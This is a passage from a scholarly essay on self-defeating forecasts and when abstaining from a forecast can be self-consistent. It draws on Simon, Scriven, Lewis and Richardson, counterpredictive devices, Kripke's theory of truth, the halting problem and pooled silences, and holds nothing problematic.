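If s is exactly 1/2, this fails for every hedge except complete silence. Publishing a number of 1/2 or less makes the probability 1 − h/2, which is above 1/2, and publishing a number above 1/2 makes it h/2, which is below 1/2. It also fails, for any s, if every published figure above 1/2 triggers the emergency plan regardless of how the figure is qualified.

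Even when a hedged forecast can come true, it does so because policymakers usually ignore it. The agency has to know how often they ignore it, as with the partly believed forecasts that Palacio-Vera discusses. If policymakers ignored the hedged forecast of 0.56 only half the time, the probability of an outbreak would be 0.35.

### Yes-or-no reports

One could instead allow only two forecasts, "outbreak" and "no outbreak". The threshold audience makes both false, because policymakers prevent the outbreak after the first and do nothing to stop it after the second.

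Continuity alone does not guarantee a fixed point when there are only two separate reports. Because neither report has others arbitrarily close to it, every function from the pair to itself is continuous, including the one that swaps them, which has no fixed point.

Adding N gives three separate reports, and every revision map on them is trivially continuous, so continuity still does not guarantee a fixed point. There are four possible revision maps on two reports, and one of them (25%) has no fixed point. On three reports there are 27 maps, and 8 of them (about 30%) have no fixed point, since a map without one can send each report to either of the other two. These counts don't show which maps occur in practice, but they do show that a longer list of reports doesn't logically make a stable one more likely.

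### Aubert's criticism of the fixed-point argument

The use of continuity in this field has been controversial for decades. In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon's proof about election forecasts illegitimately used continuous variables. He also doubted that pure mathematics can establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible, and he thought the proof was redundant because experience already shows that a published election forecast can come true. Aubert also criticized the social sciences more broadly, observing in *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (Aubert, 1984) that in many academic circles there is no better way to silence a colleague than to cite a deep theorem.

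Simon replied to Aubert, and returned to the subject fifteen years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997). The economist Steven Durlauf reviewed a book by John Barrow that repeated the objection to Simon, and wrote that it "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction. Barrow (1998) replied in *In short*, a letter to the newspaper that had printed the review, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

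Barrow's statement is too broad. A forecaster who announces a probability needs only the probability to respond continuously to the announcement, and it can do so even if every individual faces a yes-or-no choice. Where it does not, the response of a large crowd may still be nearly continuous. Suppose that 1,000 towns decide separately whether to impose distancing, that their thresholds are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and that each town that acts lowers the probability of a national outbreak by 0.0006 from a starting point of 0.9. The response function has 1,000 jumps, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But if the agency announces 0.5628, 562 towns act, and the probability is 0.9 − 562 × 0.0006 = 0.5628.

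With other thresholds there might be no exact solution, but the error would be tiny. If a response function is continuous except for jumps, and has no fixed point, then at some jump it passes from above the diagonal to below it. One end of that jump is within half its height of the diagonal, so the agency can find a number that is off by at most about half the jump's height. For the towns, this bound is 0.0003. In the threshold example, where a single authority makes a single choice, the jump has height 1 and the best number is off by 1/2. So Aubert's objection to continuous variables is serious when one decision-maker has one cutoff, but matters little when many people have different cutoffs.

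His doubt about establishing facts by mathematics is fair but limited. The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists if reactions are continuous, and only observation can show whether they are. A second critique, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, similarly holds that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" and not mathematical. The charge of redundancy is weaker, because a forecast that came true shows that a correct forecast was possible for one audience, while the theorem covers every audience with a continuous response.

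The objection about discrete choices is harder to answer for abstention. Adding more towns makes the steps in f smaller, but it does not bring N closer to the numerical reports. Here the agency itself makes the discrete choice, between issuing a forecast and issuing none.

### How common jumps are

Grunberg and Modigliani thought their conditions, boundedness and continuity, were "normally fulfilled in the world about which predictive statements are to be made". Research on elections gives their view some support. Rochberg reports a review of studies on polls and early broadcasts of results that found no evidence of a large net effect on the outcome, though it could not rule out small effects. If people's whole reaction to a forecast is small, any jumps in that reaction must also be small.

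Recent work on machine learning takes the opposite view. Farina and Perdomo write that discontinuous responses are common in practice because decision-makers act when a prediction crosses a cutoff, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) makes the same point. Farina and Perdomo's example is an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools, though the original study of that system is more cautious than their account of it. As a remedy, they let the predictor randomise.

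Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined nearly a decade of data on a prediction system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. The system gives each pupil in grades 5 to 8 a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of graduating from high school on time. It labels a pupil high risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, is below 0.785, low risk if the score minus the margin is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The state advises schools to help high-risk pupils first, so a high-risk label ought to make its own prediction less accurate by making graduation more likely.

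To find out whether it does, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils whose adjusted scores fell within 0.01 of the cutoff on either side. These pupils are nearly alike apart from their labels, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would be the effect of the label.

Changing a pupil's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6, p = 0.17). Changing it from low to moderate risk raised the chance by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1, p = 0.38). Both estimates are in the expected direction, but Perdomo and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out there being no effect. At a 75% confidence level, the interval for the high-risk label is about 0.8 to 8.8 points, which excludes zero.

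Farina and Perdomo cite the study as empirical evidence that the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff. They add a formula in which pupils above the cutoff are much less likely to graduate than those at or below it. Taken literally, the formula is the reverse of what happened, since nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. It makes sense only as a comparison between similar pupils on either side of the cutoff. For those pupils, the best estimate of the gap is about 5 percentage points, and the true gap may be zero.

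Cutoffs are common. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents said they had some kind of early-warning system by the 2014–15 school year. But the outcome jumps at a cutoff only if people act on it and their action works. Wisconsin recommends, but does not require, that schools give priority to high-risk pupils, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help those pupils effectively.

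A jump of the estimated size could still leave a pupil without a self-consistent score. Suppose the two estimates are exact and only the label affects what the school does. Suppose also that a pupil would graduate with probability 0.83 under a moderate-risk label, which is the moderate-risk group's overall rate, and therefore 0.878 under a high-risk label and 0.808 under a low-risk one. With a margin of 0.03, pupils with scores below 0.755 are labeled high-risk, those with scores above 0.815 are labeled low-risk, and the rest are labeled moderate-risk. None of the three probabilities falls in the range of scores that leads to its label, so every score is wrong for this pupil. A score of 0.80 would be exactly right, however, for a pupil whose probability under a moderate-risk label is 0.80.

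For the first pupil, a score just above 0.815 is off by only about 0.7 percentage points. Answering "no forecast" would avoid that small error but leave the school without a score.

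## Audiences that set out to defeat silence as well

Schools want their pupils to graduate, and policymakers want to prevent an outbreak. If their actions make a forecast wrong, that is a side effect. A poker player or an enemy general, by contrast, may want above all to do something the other side has not predicted.

A hostile audience can't make "no forecast" false, because that report asserts nothing. But a forecaster who abstains may still have a private view of what will happen, and other people may infer one from the silence. The audience can try to make those views wrong.

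### Scriven's argument against secret predictions

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that a determined audience could defeat even an unannounced prediction. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) starts with an insurance agent who looks at a driver's terrible record and refuses to insure the car. The driver now knows that the agent expects another serious accident, and may take more care and prove the agent wrong. An outbreak agency can also reveal its prediction through its actions. If it publishes "no forecast" but orders ten thousand hospital beds on the same day, people can infer that it expects a large outbreak.

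In another of Scriven's cases, someone tells a man who is wondering whether to marry that they already know what he will decide, but they don't reveal the prediction. If the man cares more about proving it wrong than about making the better choice, he can leave the decision to chance. With n options, the predictor then has only a 1 in n chance of being right.

Scriven points out that a person who merely suspects that someone has predicted their choice may do better than choosing at random by working out what the predictor must have concluded and then doing something else. If a surprise is worth u and there are n options, a random choice achieves it with probability 1 − 1/n, while working out the prediction and avoiding it succeeds every time. The expected gain is u/n, which is half of u with two options and a tenth with ten.

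Scriven turned this strategy into a proof. It concerns a predictor and an avoider, to use the names that later critics gave them, and has three premises:

1. The avoider chooses rationally between at least two options, is able to take any of them, and has to take one.
2. The avoider wants to falsify any prediction the predictor makes. This wish is so strong that the worst option, if it comes as a surprise, is worth more to the avoider than the best option if the predictor has foreseen it.
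3. The avoider knows all the information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies about the choice before having to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will take option A. A rational predictor then predicts A. The avoider can work out this prediction (premise 3), would rather take another option (premise 2), and is able to do so (premise 1). The avoider therefore does not take A, which contradicts the assumption. So the predictor's information implies either a false prediction or none.

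No step of the proof relies on an announcement. As Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." An agency that keeps its figure secret is no safer than one that publishes it if the audience can reconstruct the figure.

Scriven uses an experiment to argue that an avoider could defy even a predictor who knew everything. A predictor who knows very little guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has a 1 in 2 chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied the all-knowing prediction at least once.

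Scriven also claims that an avoider can falsify predictions about percentages just as easily, but his example fails when the prediction is 50%. In his example, if the predictor concludes that the avoider will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, the avoider does so (100 − r)% of the time. This response function, f(p) = 1 − p, is continuous and has a fixed point at 1/2, so a prediction of 50% comes true. To defeat every percentage, an avoider needs a discontinuous response function, as in the threshold example.

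Scriven describes such a jump in discussing Simon's theorem about election forecasts. Suppose that a candidate will get 55% of the vote if the forecast is defeat, but that some supporters desert as soon as the forecast is victory, leaving 45%. Every published forecast is then wrong. If the candidate loses only 3 percentage points through the desertions, a forecast of 52% is right. These voters need not be hostile to the pollster, though Scriven adds that a single rich avoider could spoil a forecast of Simon's kind by repeating the poll and working out how voters react to forecasts.

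### What the avoider does when there is no prediction

Scriven finds that a stuck predictor can never count on the avoider to take the best option on its merits, although the avoider may still do so. That choice would seem sensible if the avoider can see that the predictor is stuck, because there is then no prediction to falsify. But if the predictor knew that the avoider always takes the best option in this situation, the predictor would have a prediction after all, and the avoider would work that out and take something else.

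Abstention works differently against two kinds of hostile audience. A city council, for example, might rather embarrass the agency than prevent an outbreak. If the council reacts only to what the agency publishes, it can decide in advance how to respond to silence, such as by doing nothing. If the agency knows this plan, it can privately and correctly predict that an outbreak will follow its abstention.

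Suppose the council can repeat the agency's reasoning, and so reacts to the agency's private conclusion. The council plans to do nothing after an abstention. The agency finds out and concludes that an outbreak is certain. The council works this out and imposes distancing. If the agency foresees this too and concludes that there will be no outbreak, the council does nothing. Whatever the agency finally concludes is wrong. To avoid error against this council, the agency must both publish N and refrain from reaching a conclusion in private.

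Few real audiences know exactly what a predictor knows. Scriven grants this, but thinks an avoider who is wrong about what the predictor knows tends to find out when the predictor acts on a prediction, as in a limited war. He advises a predictor who has secretly gained useful information to save it until there is a lot to gain, because using the information reveals that the predictor has it. A forecaster may therefore have a reason to stay silent even when some number would be right.

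### Lewis and Richardson's reply

Scriven's third premise gives the avoider enough time and skill to repeat the predictor's calculation. A year after his paper appeared, Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the proof also needs the predictor to have enough time to finish. Otherwise, the failure shows only that this particular predictor was inadequate. Scriven took for granted that both could finish when playing against each other, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

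The predictor and the avoider each have to take account of the other's calculations. Suppose each needs at least one more step of calculation than the other performs in order to follow all of the other's reasoning. An avoider with 1,000 steps loses to a predictor with 1,001, who would lose to an avoider with 1,002. Each can beat any opponent whose number of steps is fixed, but no pair of numbers lets both follow all of the other's reasoning.

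Lewis and Richardson say this is easy to miss because the sentence "both can in principle do enough to finish" has two meanings. It may mean that for any avoider there could be a predictor who finishes, and that for any predictor there could be an avoider who does. They accept both claims. But Scriven needs it to mean that the two can finish against each other, which they see no reason to believe.

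If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is right, because the avoider never finds out what to defy. If the predictor does not finish, it can only make a blind guess, which may turn out to be right.

Scriven might try to rescue the proof by giving the avoider unlimited time, so that it could put off choosing until it had finished the calculation. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle. Unlimited time also conflicts with Scriven's own premise that the avoider calculates the prediction before a deadline for choosing.

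Lewis and Richardson are right that the proof has a gap, since two parties who each try to simulate the other may well never finish. They also think the Compatibility Premise should be rejected because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, but this will not persuade anyone who finds that conclusion plausible. Their reply matters less when the predictor's method is simple. Scriven mentions a psychologist who relies on standard test results and published theory, which the person tested can look up. Similarly, if an outbreak agency uses public data and a published model, anyone with a computer can rerun the model.

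Suppose the agency must publish its bulletin by noon on Friday, and the hostile council meets at one o'clock. If the agency finishes its calculation by noon, and the council cannot repeat it in an hour, the agency can publish "no forecast" while privately holding the correct figure. If the agency hasn't finished by noon, it can publish "no forecast" because it has none. The council may be unable to tell these two situations apart.

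But the council doesn't need to calculate anything to read the bulletin. Even a very slow council can defy a published number, or carry out its plan for silence if the agency abstains. A faster computer may therefore help the agency find out what its silence will lead to, but it cannot help the agency publish that result and still be right.

### Machines that light the other bulb

Later philosophers replaced the avoider with a machine, which removes any doubt about motives or free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with two lights. When it receives a prediction that one light will flash, it flashes the other. The box is easy to build and can exist in a fully deterministic world.

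The box receives the prediction and does not need to calculate one, so Lewis and Richardson's point about who finishes first does not apply. However much information and computing power the predictor has, its prediction will be wrong if it reaches the box before the light flashes.

In a version from Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, a superintelligent computer called SIP9000 must predict whether a blue or a red bulb will light at noon. It registers its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a blue or a red button. A small circuit, the Negator, then lights the bulb of the other colour.

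The Negator's rule covers only a blue press and a red press. If SIP9000 presses neither button, the result depends on the circuit's wiring. Suppose the blue bulb lights in that case. SIP9000 can predict this from the wiring, but if it reports the prediction by pressing the blue button, the red bulb lights instead. An engineer in the next room who sees that SIP9000 has pressed nothing can write "blue" on a piece of paper and be right, provided the paper doesn't affect the circuit.

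Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that three conditions can't all hold, though any two can: a perfect predictor predicts what the device will do, the device receives that prediction, and the device works properly. If the predictor abstains, the device receives no prediction, so the predictor can coexist with a working device and even predict what it will do.

Dorst also discusses a predictor outside the universe, and credits Rummens and Cuypers (2010) with stressing why its position is different. Its prediction is not a physical event in the device's world, so the device cannot react to it. The engineer has the same advantage on a small scale. Being outside does not protect a predictor if the device can find out the prediction in some other way. Scriven makes this point about onlookers, whom an avoider may also want to prove wrong. However, an avoider with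 n options can defy at most n − 1 different predictions at once. If one onlooker writes "blue" and another writes "red", the Negator has to make one of them right.

To defeat silence too, the Negator would have to light the opposite of whatever bulb silence implied. If silence implied blue, it would light red, but then silence would really imply red, and it would have to light blue. No interpretation of silence is consistent with that rule, just as no number satisfies f(p) = p in the threshold example. An audience can therefore falsify any reading of silence that it acts on, but some outcome must still follow silence. A real circuit does something at noon, so its builder has to settle on one response to silence, and anyone who has seen the wiring diagram can know what that response is.

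Philosophers still disagree about why a perfect predictor and a working device cannot meet. Ismael argues that no predictor inside the universe can know its complete state, which the predictor would need to be certain of the future. Dorst objects that the predictor might guess the complete state correctly, and the puzzle would then return. This dispute matters little for an abstaining predictor. Even without the complete state of the universe, SIP9000 can foresee which bulb will light after a silence if it knows that the circuit is working and that nothing will interfere with it.

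Ismael also gives an example without any time delay. Suppose an all-knowing machine displays its answers on a screen, and someone asks it, "Is the answer that is about to appear on the screen 'no'?" If it displays "no", the right answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the right answer was "no". If the machine leaves the screen blank, the correct answer is "no", because "no" did not appear. Anyone in the room can say so, but the machine cannot display that answer without making it false.

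### The liar paradox and Kripke's construction

Ismael's question resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. In a review of *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay still in exactly one hour, knowing that it can defy whatever it predicts. He calls the result "predictive paralysis" and treats it, as far as the prediction is concerned, as a variant of the liar paradox.

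A common response to the liar is to say that some sentences are neither true nor false, which resembles adding N to a list of possible reports. Treating "This sentence is false" as neither blocks the argument that led from each value to the other. But if "This sentence is not true", which philosophers call the strengthened liar, is neither true nor false, then it is not true. That is what the sentence says, so it seems to be true after all.

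The Negator shows the same difference. If neither bulb lights when SIP9000 presses no button, then neither "blue" nor "red" is a correct prediction when it abstains, as with the ordinary liar. But with the wiring described earlier, the blue bulb lights whenever SIP9000 has not pressed the blue button. That includes pressing nothing, just as "not true" includes sentences that are neither true nor false, so "blue" is the correct prediction when SIP9000 abstains.

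In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke showed how a language can contain its own word "true" and still be consistent. His construction proceeds in stages, starting with "true" undefined for every sentence. Sentences that don't use the word, such as "Snow is white", are true or false depending on the facts. At the next stage, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true. The stage after that assigns true or false to sentences about that sentence, and so on.

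If a sentence has no truth value yet, neither does the claim that it is true or the denial of that claim. But a compound sentence can get a value before all its parts do if one part is enough to decide it. For example, "Snow is white or this sentence is false" is true because snow is white.

Later stages add verdicts but never withdraw any, so the process must reach a fixed point, possibly after infinitely many stages, where nothing is left to add. The word "true" then applies to exactly the sentences that come out true. "This sentence is false" never gets a value. "This sentence is true" doesn't get one from this process either, though one could consistently make it true or false, much as a bank run may have several self-consistent forecasts.

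The strengthened liar also never gets a value, so the language remains consistent. Since it has no value, the strengthened liar is not true, but we can't truthfully state this inside Kripke's language, because the sentence that would express this is the strengthened liar itself. If we added an expression for "not true" that also covered sentences without a value, the paradox would return. We therefore need a richer language to describe the gaps fully, and Kripke acknowledged that this might be a weakness of the theory.

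The proof that Kripke's process reaches a fixed point depends on the fact that more information never leads to the withdrawal of a verdict, and doesn't use continuity. A similar condition can be stated for an agency's revision map T, which takes each report to the one the agency would prefer after working out that report's effects. Here N counts as less informative than any number, and no number counts as more informative than another. The condition then requires that if T revises N to a number, it also revises every number to that same number.

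If T satisfies this condition, a stable report exists. If T(N) = N, then N is stable. Otherwise T(N) is some number q, and T(p) must also be q for every number p, because the agency may not change q once it has reached it. So T(q) = q, and q is stable. But the condition is very demanding, because unless abstention is stable, the agency must end up with the same number whatever it considers reporting. The earlier example of the erratic public violates the condition, since the agency moves from silence to 1/2 and then withdraws it.

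In Kripke's construction, the rules for evaluating sentences make one gap lead to others. If a sentence has no truth value, the statement that it is true has none either. Unlike a truth-value gap, a report of N is an act that people respond to, and no rule limits how the agency's audience may react. Kripke's fixed point therefore gives no reason to expect abstention to be stable.

### The halting problem and the difference between silence and delay

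The halting problem might seem a closer match, because a computer program can respond to another program's answer. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Dorst describes the proof in terms of a counterpredictive machine. Suppose someone claims to have written a program H that always determines this correctly. We write another program, D, which runs H to predict what D itself will do. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either output is wrong, so the claim about H is false.

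If H may also answer "don't know", it can avoid ever being wrong by giving that answer to every question. But D can have an instruction for that answer too. If the instruction is to stop, D stops after H answers "don't know", and the correct answer was "stops", which H could not have given without making it false. SIP9000 is in the same position when it abstains and the blue bulb lights.

If H never answers, however, D waits for a reply forever. D cannot have an instruction that begins "if H never answers", because however long it has waited, the answer might arrive at the next step. Someone may be able to prove for a particular program that no answer will come, but no general method can do this for every program, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

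An outside observer may still know what D will do. Suppose we have proved that H never gives a wrong answer and never answers "don't know". Both remaining answers about D would be wrong, so H gives neither, and D waits forever for an answer. We can therefore conclude that D runs forever, but if H gave that answer, D would receive it and stop.

Silence is observable if the audience can tell by some point that no forecast is coming, and unobservable if one might still come however long the audience waits. An agency that prints "no forecast" in its Friday bulletin is observably silent. If an agency publishes at irregular intervals and has published nothing for a while, its silence is unobservable. A hostile council can plan a special response to the "no forecast" bulletin, but not to the irregular agency's refusal to forecast. At most, it can adopt a rule such as "keep the schools open until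 a forecast arrives", which it will follow whether the agency is refusing or just slow.

A deadline makes silence observable. D could wait a million steps for its copy of H to answer and then stop running. A separate copy of H might run longer and correctly answer "stops", but by then D has stopped waiting for its own copy. This matches the case in which Lewis and Richardson's predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't. Likewise, if the council must decide about the schools on 1 October, it can treat any forecast that hasn't arrived by then as an abstention. This gives the council a definite signal, but it can no longer distinguish an agency that refused from one that needed another day.

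The avoider in Scriven's proof can defeat a secret prediction even if it cannot observe whether the predictor is silent. It needs only the predictor's information and enough time to repeat the predictor's reasoning.

Scholars disagree about how much the halting problem explains. Takács reports that Victor Gijsbers argues that the paradox of the counterpredictive device has the same structure as Turing's proof, so even a predictor outside the universe will fail if the device can run the predictor's procedure. Takács agrees, but reports that Rummens rejects the argument as an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents. Ismael, discussing a related argument by Seth Lloyd about free will, denies that computational limits are needed. If you could simulate your own decision in advance, you could use the result to decide differently, and solving the halting problem would not change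 that.

Each side has a good case for a different kind of audience. The Negator reacts to a published prediction, and no undecidable problem arises because it has so few possible inputs that one can list its response to each. Scriven's avoider has to run the predictor's own procedure, as D does, so Turing's proof applies much better to it.

Forecasting an outbreak differs from the halting problem in two ways. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but the agency may face only one council, whose plan for silence could be a single line in its minutes. Also, when H never answers, D waits forever, which is the event H had to predict. An outbreak, however, has either happened or not by the end of the winter, even if the council never learned whether a forecast was coming.

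## What an audience infers from silence, and when pooling gives it a stable meaning

Few audiences are as determined as the hostile council, and many people who hear "no forecast" infer nothing from it and act on what they already believed. Suppose the policymakers in the threshold example put the risk at 20% before the bulletin, and still do after reading "no forecast". Since 0.2 is below 1/2, they do nothing, the outbreak is certain, and s = 1. The agency can write 1 in its private notes and be right. Heitzig treats the reaction to an empty answer this way, as a "no-information baseline".

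The private forecast is correct here because the policymakers wrongly put the chance of an outbreak after silence at 20%, when an outbreak follows every silence. If they keep count, they will eventually raise their estimate above 1/2 and impose distancing, and s will fall to 0. Whether abstention can last depends on whether people could hold any belief about silence that experience would not overturn.

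### The decoding equation

Suppose that people infer a probability d from silence, and that from here on they react to whatever they believe, whether they read it in a bulletin or worked it out for themselves. Suppose also that the agency abstains in several situations, numbered 1 to n, which the audience cannot tell apart. Let wᵢ be the share of the agency's silences that occur in situation i, and let fᵢ(d) be the probability of the event in situation i when people believe d. Over all the silences, the event then happens with probability

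A(d) = w₁f₁(d) + w₂f₂(d) + … + wₙfₙ(d).

A is the average reaction to believing d. The audience has decoded silence correctly if

d = A(d).

This decoding equation is the condition d = f(N), with f(N) written out as an average over the situations in which the agency abstains. Each situation's weight is its share of the winters in which the agency abstains, so a common situation in which the agency always announces a number has zero weight.

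If the agency abstains in only one situation, or if people can work out which situation they are in, silence is revealing. The average then has a single term, and the equation becomes d = f(d), which numerical forecasts must also satisfy. This equation has no solution in the threshold example, so an audience that perfectly understands a revealing silence has no consistent belief available.

### Pools of thresholds

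Pooling means giving the same report in several situations. Suppose the public takes more care when it thinks an outbreak is more likely, and each winter brings one of two strains of a virus. The mild strain dies out if people put the probability of an outbreak above 0.3, and the severe strain dies out only if they put it above 0.7. Otherwise, the outbreak is certain. The agency's laboratory can identify the strain, but the public cannot.

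No numerical forecast is self-consistent for either strain, because each is the threshold example with 0.3 or 0.7 in place of 1/2. But suppose the two strains are equally common and the agency abstains every winter. If people take silence to mean a 50% chance of an outbreak, they are careful enough to stop the mild strain but not the severe one. Outbreaks then occur in half the winters, so 50% is correct.

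The result depends on the thresholds and on how often each one occurs. The table compares four pools.

| Thresholds in the pool | Average reaction A(d) | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7, equally likely | 1 up to 0.3, then 0.5 up to 0.7, then 0 | d = 0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.4, equally likely | 1 up to 0.3, then 0.5 up to 0.4, then 0 | none |
| 0.3 with weight 0.65, 0.4 with weight 0.35 | 1 up to 0.3, then 0.35 up to 0.4, then 0 | d = 0.35 |
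| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 − d | d = 0.5 |

In the second pool, outbreaks follow half the silences only if people believe something above 0.3 and no higher than 0.4, and 0.5 is outside that range. Changing the weights fixes this by moving the middle step of A to 0.35, which is inside it. For these two thresholds, any weight on 0.3 from 0.6 up to (but not including) 0.7 works. In general, if the thresholds are a and b, with a below b, the weight on a must be at least 1 − b and less than 1 − a. This range has width b − a, so the closer together the thresholds are, the more precisely the weights must be set.

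In a pool with no solution, the public's estimate never settles on a correct value. Suppose that in the second pool people estimate the probability of an outbreak after a silence by the fraction of past silences that ended in one. While this estimate is between 0.3 and 0.4, half of the new silences end in an outbreak, which pushes it up. Once it passes 0.4, none do, and it falls again, so it ends up hovering around 0.4. In about four winters out of five the estimate is at or just below 0.4 and the true probability is 0.5, and in the rest it is just above 0.4 and the true probability is 0.

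### The general condition

In any pool of thresholds, A starts at 1 when d = 0 and drops at each threshold by that threshold's share of the silences. Because the diagonal rises and A never does, their graphs meet at most once, so silence has at most one stable meaning.

They fail to meet only if a single drop takes A across the diagonal. Write P for the share of silences with a given property and t for the threshold. The decoding equation has no solution exactly when some number c satisfies

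P(t ≥ c) > c ≥ P(t > c).

In the second pool, c = 0.4 satisfies this, because half the silences have a threshold of 0.4 and none has a higher one. A drop that ends on the diagonal also counts as crossing it, because the outbreak still happens at the threshold itself.

Reactions need not take this all-or-nothing form. As with a single response function, an average reaction that is continuous except for some jumps must have a solution if no jump goes from above the diagonal to below it. If reactions can rise as well as fall, a solution may exist even when there is such a jump.

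Pooling helps by breaking one large jump into smaller ones. The 1,000 towns with different cutoffs split the jump within a single winter, and a pool splits it across winters. If no single threshold accounts for more than 2% of the silences, some value of d is off by at most about one percentage point, even when there is no exact solution.

When a pool gives silence no stable meaning, an agency can sometimes fix this by abstaining more often. Suppose strains with thresholds 0.3 and 0.4 occur in equal numbers, and that in some other winters no virus is circulating, so an outbreak is impossible whatever people believe. A forecast of 0 would be correct in those winters, but suppose the agency stays silent in enough of them to make up 30% of its silences. Each strain then accounts for 35% of the silences. If people respond to silence by believing the chance of an outbreak is 0.35, they stop the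 strain with the lower threshold but not the other, and outbreaks follow 35% of the silences. The agency has given silence a stable meaning by withholding forecasts that would have been true and reassuring. An agency that follows the rule "abstain exactly when no number is self-consistent" cannot do this, so it has to accept whatever pool it gets.

### Clues about the situation

This assumes that the public cannot tell which situation it is in. If a newspaper names the strain, people know which strain is behind each silence, and the solution disappears. Even an unreliable clue can eliminate it. Suppose the two strains, with thresholds 0.3 and 0.7, are equally common, and people see hospital figures that point to the correct strain 80% of the time. When the figures point to the mild strain, the strain is actually severe in only 20% of winters. A belief between 0.3 and 0.7 would then be followed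 by an outbreak 20% of the time, which is outside that range. When the figures point to the severe strain, the outbreak rate would be 80%, also outside the range. So people have no consistent belief in either case.

If the figures are right only 60% of the time, both cases have a solution. People should give the severe strain a probability of 0.4 when the figures point to the mild strain and 0.6 when they point to the severe one. This pool remains stable with any clue that is right less than 70% of the time.

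A pool with many thresholds is less easily disrupted when people learn something about the threshold. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If people learn that this winter's threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6, the solution is still d = 0.5. If they learn that it is between 0 and 0.1, the solution is d = 1/11, or about 0.09. Silence keeps a stable meaning unless people learn the threshold exactly, or nearly enough that a single value dominates.

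Whether pooling works also depends on whether the audience knows the threshold. In the story of the two strains, the threshold is a fact about the virus, which people may well not know. In the original threshold example, it is a cutoff in the policymakers' own emergency plan. Even if that cutoff changes from winter to winter, the policymakers know which one is in force, so they can work out which situation they are in, and the agency's silence is revealing to them however many situations it pools. Pooling could still work if the bulletin's readers don't set the cutoffs, as with a public that doesn't know at what point its regional health offices will act.

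### Right on average and wrong in every winter

In the pool of mild and severe strains, people who take silence to mean a 50% chance of an outbreak are right on average. A bookmaker who offered even odds on an outbreak after every silence would break even in the long run. But in any one winter the outbreak is either certain or impossible, so the 50% belief is off by 1/2, as much as the best number in the original threshold example. Pooling makes the errors cancel across winters without making the error in any one winter smaller.

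Perdomo describes a range of standards between these two. The weakest, which Perdomo attributes to the papers of 1954, requires the average forecast to equal the average outcome. Stricter standards require the averages to match within particular groups of cases and for each value of the forecast. The strictest requires the forecast to equal the probability of the outcome given everything recorded about the case. The decoded value meets the weakest standard but fails the strictest if the records include the strain.

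Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass a very large family of such checks while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The belief that silence means 50% has the same weakness. Its average squared error is 0.25, exactly the variance of an event that happens half the time, so it does not help anyone tell winters with outbreaks from winters without them.

The audience has done as well as it can with what it knows, since every probability is arguably an average over situations that someone cannot tell apart. Nobody calls a forecast of a 50% chance of rain a failure just because a more knowledgeable observer might know that it will certainly rain. This argument defends the agency less well, because its laboratory has identified the strain. The agency knows whether this winter's silence will end in an outbreak, and the pool is stable only because the agency withholds that knowledge.

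### Announcing the number instead

Suppose the agency announces "50%" every winter instead of abstaining, whichever strain is circulating. If people believe the announcement, they stop the mild strain but not the severe one, and outbreaks follow half the announcements. The announcement has the same effect as silence did and is equally accurate.

This holds for every pool, provided that reactions depend only on beliefs. Silence has the stable meaning d if d = A(d), and the same condition makes the number d correct on average if the agency announces it in those situations instead. An abstention therefore has a stable meaning exactly when some number would have worked in its place. The same would be true of an arbitrary word, such as "blue", published in all these situations. With the thresholds 0.3 and 0.4 in equal numbers, no number works, so silence fails too.

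The solution therefore comes from coarse reporting, in which the agency gives the same report in situations where its own information differs. If the agency announced a different number for each strain, the audience could infer the strain, and both numbers would be wrong. The four-step argument for abstention attributes the result to the extra symbol N, but it comes from using any symbol less precisely.

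Silence still differs from an announcement of 50%. An agency that knows the strain and announces 50% is stating a probability it does not hold. Abstaining avoids this, which may matter to an agency that has promised never to publish a figure it disbelieves. But people can understand "50%" the first time they see it, while they need experience or a good theory of the agency to interpret silence. The meaning of silence also shifts whenever the agency has a new reason to be silent, such as a strike or a broken laboratory, because each new reason changes the weights.

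The equivalence does not hold if people react to the form of a report as well as to what they believe. For example, the emergency plan responds only to published figures, so silence can succeed where a number fails, but this would not involve any pooling.

### How inference can break up a pool

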